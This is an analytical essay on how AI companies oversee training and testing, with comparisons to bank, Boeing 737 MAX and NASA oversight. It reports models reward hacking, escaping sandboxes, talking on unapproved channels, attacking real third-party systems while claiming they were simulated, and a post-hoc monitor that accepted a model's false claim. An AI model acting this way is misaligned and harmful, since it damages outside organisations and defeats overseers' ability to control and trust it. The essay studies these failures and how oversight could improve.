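Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, of which 120 are flawed. Its software flags 100 of the flawed ones, misses the other 20, and also flags 100 sound ones. Half of the flags are false alarms, so reviewers come to expect them. If the reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the flawed environments they see, the number of flawed environments in use doubles from 20 to 40, even though the reviewers judged most cases correctly.

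These were mostly missed signals. The reviewers had the duty to judge the flags and access to the environments, and presumably most had the skill, but they lacked time. Adding a second group of equally hurried reviewers might have done little good. Anthropic also found a problem that looks more like a blind spot. Misconfigured software had allowed some runs to train on a model's written reasoning, which developers avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. The company traced the fault to several settings and found other problems caused by untidy code that had built up over time.

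In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The teams responsible for monitoring and quality rebuilt the system, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. This resembles the division of work that US bank supervisors allowed in 2011, with builders doing much of the testing and someone else judging it. Unlike hiring more reviewers, the freeze also stopped new work from arriving while the reviewers caught up.

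During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Because these environments were already in use, the figure gives some idea of how much the earlier vetting had missed. It doesn't measure how much harm the flagged environments did, since a broken task may teach a model nothing.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments, all known to be open to cheating, to test the effect of flawed environments. In simulated tests, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misconduct, but the effect could be much weaker in production training, which mixes flawed environments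 with many sound ones.

OpenAI's figures suggest that broken tests are risky too. Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved channel. Some may have been possible but very hard. Still, a model that can't finish a task honestly has more reason to look for another way. A list of the unsolved tasks would have been easy to produce. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution before they run it.

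OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. It found that complex cheating and unapproved communication had both become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that this behaviour "was not that hidden". That may be a little unfair, because OpenAI found the trends with monitors it had tuned to detect them, but it would be a fair criticism of any company that failed to look for such behaviour now.

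### Were the models to blame instead?

All this depends on the important failures being organisational. Another explanation is that the models were at fault instead, and that a better-behaved model would have stopped when it reached real systems, regardless of who had left the connection open.

Anthropic has moved part of the way towards that view. On 30 July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developers want), because the model had been told it was in a simulation and regularly wrote that it was. By 31 August the company blamed both operations and alignment. On 9 September it reported two faults in the models: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the work to continue. It also conceded that it should not have used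 Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The best evidence for the change of mind comes from experiments on the Claude Mythos 5 transcript that worried Anthropic most. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

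The other models' behaviour was less clear-cut. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a target it had recognised as real, but it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But it kept going in most re-runs, so the original result may have been luck.

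A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also suggests that operational mistakes alone don't explain the incidents. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, so there was no misunderstanding about whether the model was online. The model still went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

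Both explanations can be right, because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Anthropic still believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. Even its newer models misbehaved in about 30% of the simulated tests, so nobody could have relied on the model to behave well. But sandboxes are not fully reliable either. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and its models still got out through previously unknown flaws.

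In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's new safeguards but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. That is a good reason to work on the models as well, but tests still need monitoring in the meantime, because it is also how developers learn that a model behaves this way.

The alignment findings also reveal another gap, in Anthropic's pre-release audits, which tested its models for bad behaviour but gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. The auditors were responsible for finding dangerous behaviour and had direct access to the models. Whether they could reasonably have thought of that test is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic expects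 that other gaps remain.

More monitoring would not have caught everything. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the first three incidents, and those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that looked only at the network traffic would not have seen that claim.

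It is also unclear how much the newer models have improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why its successors behaved better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be able to tell when they are being tested, in which case a good score is weaker evidence of how they would act in an unsupervised run.

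### What independent investigators could examine

Almost everything known about who missed what comes from the companies themselves, but OpenAI did invite three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, onto its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated during the incident, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They studied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, though the company could remove non-public information from their report.

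The investigation by Wijk and colleagues strengthens the case that the models' behaviour was a real cause, since they found that agents recognised the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway. It reveals little about oversight. It covered 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week, so it excluded the observation in May. The June alert and the response on 5 July fell within those dates, but the group was studying the models' behaviour, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The group therefore did not test the company's explanation of why its early warnings came to nothing.

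METR has published less about Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but required no redactions. METR also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them (METR, 2026).

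METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents should be more revealing. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. Investigators could therefore ask staff who they thought was checking the connection. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks and could be extended, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

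## Who approves what in frontier AI companies

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to clarify which staff could stop a run and who could approve a restart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish documents on how they decide whether a model is safe enough to train, use and release. Outsiders can learn from these documents who has formal authority, but rarely whether anyone uses it.

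At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, research and engineering teams build the models, and specialist safety teams run most of the tests, with some help from outside evaluators. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring software pages its safety, security and research teams, and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic has teams for monitoring and quality in training. Google DeepMind's framework describes regular tests for dangerous capabilities but names no monitoring team.

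The table shows who approves each stage and who can halt it. "Nobody named" means the company's published framework identifies no person, post or group, though somebody inside the company may still make the decision.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Approves: research lead or vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto (still being introduced). Halts: safety, security and research teams, after an alert | Approves: Responsible Scaling Officer, where the policy applies. Halts: **nobody named** | Approves: **nobody named**. Halts: **nobody named** |
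| Staff use | Approves: **nobody named**, though the Safety Advisory Group may review the decision. Halts: the same three teams, after an alert | Approves: Responsible Scaling Officer, where the policy applies. Halts: **nobody named** | Approves: a governance body, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research skills. Halts: **nobody named** |
| Release | Approves: leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. Halts: the board's Safety and Security Committee | Approves: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Halts: the same two, by withholding approval | Approves: a governance body. Halts: the same body, by rejecting the safety case |
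| Later changes | **Nobody named** to decide whether a change needs a new assessment | **Nobody named** for individual changes | **Nobody named** |

Release is the only stage at which all three companies name both an approver and someone who can block it. The last row, which covers changes to systems already in use, is almost empty, although such changes caused most of the product faults of 2025 and 2026.

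### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI works under two overlapping frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the older one as still the foundation of its approach.

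The new framework covers four risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A harm counts as severe if, for example, a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. For most of these risks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A tier 1 model helps an attacker about as much as public sources do, while a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself. Before release, staff test whether the model may have reached a higher tier. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as being in the higher tier because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

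The framework's section on responsibility is one page long and names companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. OpenAI is far more specific about who may propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Readers have to consult the *Preparedness Framework* to find out who decides on a release.

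OpenAI also promises to update its published risk report on a model if the grounds for accepting the risk weaken, for instance because people start using the model in more dangerous ways. It will consider an update at least every six months, but won't think one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. A new system prompt or default setting can change a model's behaviour without changing its capabilities, so under the first exception OpenAI could leave the report as it is after such a change. Someone would have to recognise that the change had raised the risk, and the framework doesn't assign that job to anyone.

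*Not For Private Gain* (2026), written by staff of two advocacy groups that regard OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, calls OpenAI's new framework a "watered-down version" of the older *Preparedness Framework*. Under the older framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The new framework doesn't give the group that responsibility. It also mostly leaves out models that only staff use, and OpenAI "may" consult outside experts where it had earlier committed to working with them.

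The critics add that OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the new framework. A company has an obvious reason to promise less when breaking a promise can bring a fine. OpenAI's older commitments still apply and contain its clearest assignment of responsibility, but they are harder to enforce.

### Vetoes, stage reviews and a 35-second stop

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases would let any of several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto a large training run before it begins or continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜, describes the steps that come first. The training team writes a case covering the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report before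 the case goes to the leaders.

The dissent report is the most promising part, because it makes one person responsible for arguing against the run. Its usefulness depends heavily on whom the company picks. A close colleague of the builders would have the access and skill to find a gap but might share their assumptions and their deadline. Someone who works less closely with them would need time and access to learn how the run works.

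OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. US bank supervisors used a similar incentive in 2011, but for validators, based on the quality of their validation work. Applying it to builders encourages them to prevent incidents but also gives them a reason not to report them. The guidelines reduce that temptation by requiring tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, tests and staff use, and by giving auditors enough access to check the safety case.

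Two other provisions cover problems found after approval. If staff discover something that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on that safety case. It also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data for another model or grading that model's answers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A reviewer who examined only the second model would not know that it had learned from a misaligned one.

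The vetoes may be less independent than they look. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). By August, OpenAI was calling Saachi Jain its head of safety. If the person in that post answers to whoever runs research, all three vetoes belong to one chain of command. The research leaders' vetoes do no harm, because any single veto is enough to stop a run. But the head of safety, who is the person most likely to object when research wants to go ahead, would be objecting to a superior.

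The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denies this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that separate leaders now handle subjects such as cyber and biological risk. OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. The arrangement puts each analyst closer to the engineers, who know the models best, and avoids relying on a central team whose warnings can be recorded and then ignored. But a danger that combines two subjects, such as a model that uses hacking skills to speed up its own improvement, may be covered by neither leader unless Jain notices it. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the team, has moved to work on self-improving AI, and it is unclear who is now head of preparedness, one of the posts listed in the May framework.

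In November OpenAI divided model development and release into three stages: research in a sealed environment, staff use outside that environment, and release. A model can't move to the next stage until both it and its safeguards pass a safety review. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions and the board's committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The word "may" makes it unclear who conducts the review when the group doesn't. This matters most at the second stage, when the model first gains access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI prepares for that stage partly by replaying records of real coding sessions to see how the new model would behave.

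OpenAI has made it much easier to stop a research model once somebody gives the order. A central system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. The models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

The order to stop can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this alert was in the top category, as an unexpected internet connection presumably should be, the teams took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had allowed since August for ruling out a false alarm. OpenAI pages three teams at once and expects "those teams" to act, so each could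 wait for the others to act. Naming one team to decide first would help.

### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, ranks above the executives. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is the only member of the nonprofit's board who doesn't also sit on the company's board. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release.

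In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that, more often, its requests for information had caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back. His sworn testimony is better evidence that the committee uses its power than anything in the frameworks. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays, and his testimony doesn't establish whether the models were any safer afterwards.

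The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. It is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its definition of "safety and security". The scope of that right could matter. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to examine it.

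The committee has a duty to oversee safety, and at least its chair has the skill to do so, but its access to information is uncertain. All its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff, so it probably depends on what the company decides to tell it. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the agents' unapproved messages before July. If it didn't, it was in much the same position as the NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch without hearing about the engineers' objections.

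Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. Critics take this as a sign that the nonprofit doesn't see oversight as its job. They may be reading too much into an answer to a question about research staff, since a board can oversee safety work without doing any itself. It is still an odd answer from the chair of the body responsible for that oversight.

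### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken the policy. For major decisions, the officer acts with the chief executive. This arrangement is clearer than a committee because everyone knows whom to ask, but it leaves major decisions to two people who want the company to succeed.

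In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version relies more on risk reports, published every few months, in which the company explains what its models can do, how they might cause serious harm, what protections it has and how much risk remains.

At Anthropic, one group writes a risk report, a different internal team reviews the draft, and an outside organisation may then give its own opinion. The company tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work. Its alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Both reviews, which Anthropic published, broadly accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning.

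A risk report also covers the whole company. Writing one means considering together the models, the safeguards and the way staff use them, which may reveal combined effects that a review of one release would miss. But a report published every few months will be out of date on some points by the time anyone reads it.

The reviewers also depend heavily on the text they are given. When METR's researchers assessed part of the August 2026 report, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it. A reader can find gaps in an argument that way, but if the argument assumes that a sandbox is offline, the reader can't discover that it isn't. Bank supervisors would recognise looking for gaps as a review of conceptual soundness and checking the sandbox as process verification. JPMorgan's model passed the conceptual review without getting process verification.

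Neither set of reviewers can block a model, but an outside review can still have consequences. MPR News reports that a November review of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

Google DeepMind discloses the least about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case before general release, and an appropriate governance body must find the case adequate. The 2025 versions extended safety cases to some large-scale uses inside the company. An early 2025 version gave examples of suitable bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, but did not say which body would make which decision. A large company may reasonably want that flexibility, but it leaves outsiders with almost no way to check afterwards whether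 the right people reviewed a model.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can sign a voluntary code of practice and use it to demonstrate that they comply. The code asks signatories to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** goes to the board in its supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body.
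- **Ownership**, meaning the day-to-day management of the risks, goes to suitable executives, who may pass parts of it to the managers of research or product teams.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one senior executive who is not also in charge of core business activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development.
- **Assurance**, meaning an independent opinion on whether the other arrangements work, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

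This is close to the three lines of defence, with the board on top. Under the code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The American definition of effective challenge did not include access to information.

In its May framework, OpenAI publicly assigns only the first of the four roles, which goes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It names no executive for support and monitoring. If the executive who took over safety in July also runs research, the code would bar that person from the role. OpenAI may well have named someone in the fuller document that the code requires, which regulators can check, but the public has only a summary.

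California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less prescriptive. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their internal governance practices, but the law doesn't require a separate risk function or specify who must approve a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Naming decision-makers and deadlines gives the state more to enforce, so companies have an incentive to write their frameworks in general terms.

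SB 53 also helps by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter, so a warning that managers have overruled can still reach the board. The law is less useful for failures that nobody has noticed, because it depends on an employee having a concern to report.

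### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argued for a fuller version of this structure before either law existed. In his scheme, research and product teams would be the first line, and specialists in areas such as law and ethics would support the risk function in the second. He expected that the company would find gaps in its risk coverage, its existing practices would work better, and the board would be better able to supervise management.

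The first benefit matters most here, because a company that has to write down which line covers each risk can see which risks no line covers. If Anthropic and Irregular had listed every condition their tests relied on and who was responsible for each, they might have found that nobody was responsible for "the machines are offline." The exercise works only for conditions that somebody thinks to write down.

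Schuett's later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, concentrates on the third line. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and managers may not realise that their own methods for finding them are weak. Internal auditors could test those methods and report the results directly to the board. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. Outside auditors would still be useful, but internal auditors work inside the company all year and know where the records are.

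Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is especially serious in AI, because few people can judge whether a test for deception works, and most of them already have jobs building or evaluating models. An annual audit can cover a process, but it would struggle to keep up with products that a company may change many times a week.

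Many of the failures of 2026 didn't take much expertise to find, which weakens the objection about skill. An auditor with no training in machine learning could have asked who had tested the sandbox's connection, when, and where the result was, and could have compared the times on an alert with the 30-minute rule. Finding subtler failures, such as a safety test that measures the wrong thing, would take a specialist.

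There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk, even at banks. The best argument for trying internal audit at an AI company is therefore that it would cost little compared with training a model and would give the board a source of information that managers don't control. Most of that benefit would disappear if the auditors reported to the chief executive rather than the board. OpenAI's May framework mentions audits of its information security and legal reviews of its risk management, but no internal audit function for model risks.

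### Talking to outsiders: the OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators usually learn what a company has overlooked by talking to its employees. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how unclear the rules for those conversations could be. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

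OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what they had shared.

The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he was given no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead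 of the company's near-term interests.

Both sides appear to accept that OpenAI staff were supposed to talk to METR, but they disagree about whether these conversations broke a clear rule. OpenAI could be right that the researchers shared something they shouldn't have, and a company that holds dangerous models needs to protect information about them. The researchers could also be right that nobody had told them what they weren't allowed to share. An outsider would need the wording of the policy, the messages and some idea of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same to decide between the accounts, and none of these is public.

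The dismissals could also affect people who weren't involved in the dispute. In a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, the three wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They had already left and had an interest in saying this, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the rule without revealing the information it protects.

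SB 53 would not obviously help such an employee. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. An engineer who suspects that an evaluator has misunderstood how a test works has no violation to report to the attorney general. Yet small corrections like this allow people who each know half of a problem to combine what they know, which did not happen at Hixon.

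OpenAI has since opened two more formal channels. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and if people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The assessors from four outside organisations who began work on site in November can also speak to some employees. However, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four seemed to have that permission.

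Apollo Research, one of the four, explained that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

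The list helps OpenAI protect secrets, and employees on it know that they are allowed to talk, which the three researchers might have found useful. But OpenAI chooses the list, so it probably consists of people whose knowledge managers already consider relevant. Von Arx said of interviews with staff, "They help you find your blind spots." The employee who could reveal a blind spot may be someone neither OpenAI nor the assessors thought to include.

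## Keeping validators independent without leaving gaps

Validators on the builders' team learn more from the builders but are less independent than validators who work separately. The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November have no launch date to meet, but they can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's own safety staff can see much more, but they work for executives who want to release models.

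Part of the trade-off between independence and knowledge is avoidable. Validators' independence depends largely on who sets their pay, who can promote or dismiss them, and whether they are responsible for meeting the deadline. Their knowledge of a model depends on what they can read, which meetings they attend and whom they can question. A bank can let its validators read the builders' code and messages without changing who sets their pay.

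Familiarity is harder to deal with, because a validator who works alongside the builders for a year may stop finding any of their choices odd. An organisation can avoid this by paying for enough separate validators to learn the system for themselves, but then it pays for much of the same expertise twice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: too little of both

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) wrongly pushed the nose down.

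MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing, and it could issue its command repeatedly. The FAA (2021) later listed both features as safety issues.

Boeing had designed the MAX's version of MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, it made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds, where the plane had behaved badly near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had analysed revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with revision E, but the team found no documented safety analysis of anything after revision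 C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need for a new analysis.

Boeing also relied on pilots to correct any mistake the software made, and assumed they would respond within four seconds. In that time the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees a second, would move about 1.1 degrees, which should have been easy to overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face about 2.2 degrees. A NASA study that the team cites found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the official guidance allows, even when they expected the problem.

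Boeing made a subtler mistake in its analysis of sensor failures. It examined only the worst case, in which one angle sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a lesser fault, a false reading from one sensor, much more dangerous.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals told investigators nobody had mentioned the changes.

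The validators' independence from Boeing was also weak. The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called delegates, approve certification work on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then passed them to the delegates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the delegates. It also found that they had to try to settle difficult questions inside Boeing's organisation before involving the FAA's experts, which restricted the flow of information to the FAA.

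The FAA's certification engineers were responsible for judging the system but lacked the access they needed, so for them this was a blind spot caused by a change made after the check. Boeing's own teams, however, had made the change, owned the old analysis and presumably had the skill to connect the two. Strictly speaking, then, the failure was a missed signal at Boeing that the FAA was badly placed to catch. Each system team at Boeing both designed its system and assessed its safety. A safety group separate from the designers might have caught the problem, but the review team could not establish whether Boeing had one.

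The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it reached that view with hindsight, after the crashes. The FAA office had only two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the work. The team did not object to delegation, provided that the regulator stays engaged. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA first reviewed the software in detail in January 2019, between the two accidents, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

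### NASA's independent authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the shuttle's safety staff were too dependent and too remote. The shuttle programme paid for the safety experts who oversaw it and could decide how much of their time to buy. System safety engineers worked apart from the mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. In meetings, programme staff nearly always had more information and analytical capacity than the safety staff.

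The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority. It would own the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick.

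In support, the board described organisations that seemed to combine independence with knowledge. The Aerospace Corporation, which verifies launches for the US Air Force, follows each rocket from its design requirements to a review after the flight. It has its own laboratories and no schedule to meet. The board credited it with helping to cut the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. That comparison is weak, because the rockets and customers differed and the figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum. The arrangement was also expensive. The corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff, which let it know the rockets well without joining the teams that built them.

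NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer. Experts called warrant holders made the technical decisions, helped by "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects. SpaceNews reports that a technical assistant on the space station programme said at a 2005 NASA conference that the changes did not necessarily reach staff below management. NASA later split the role among technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which are still part of its project rules.

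*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) gives the most detailed early assessment of the new authority. It describes 200 simulations of the shuttle programme, which varied the authority's features by up to 30%. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it gained credibility quickly, then lost it, and accidents became frequent. Even the successful runs showed a slow decline, because years without accidents made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved the money elsewhere.

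The researchers assumed that an effective authority reduces risk, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the decline they describe has happened at NASA before. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that NASA created a strong safety programme after the Apollo fire of 1967. By the time of the Columbia accident, they say, the programme still had its name but had lost most of its important functions.

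### Five remedies compared

An organisation that wants some of both has several options short of creating its own Aerospace Corporation.

| Remedy | Blind spots it can close | Main cost | Likely way to fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named owner from training to retirement | Unassigned checks | A senior person's time on every model | The owner also has to meet the deadline | Accident reports, which point both ways |
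| Validators test the system as deployed | Unassigned checks on the running system, combined effects | Access to live systems, slower releases | The test differs from real use | Individual cases |
| Written assumptions with re-check triggers | Post-approval changes | Upkeep and false alarms | The builder decides that a change is minor | Mixed hospital studies, plus accident reports |
| Validators sit with builders but report elsewhere | Combined effects, post-approval changes | More validators | Validators adopt the builders' priorities | Accident reports and one simulation |
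| Audit team looks for missing checks | Unassigned checks | A small team and other people's time | Managers don't act on the findings | One mapping exercise, plus accident reports |

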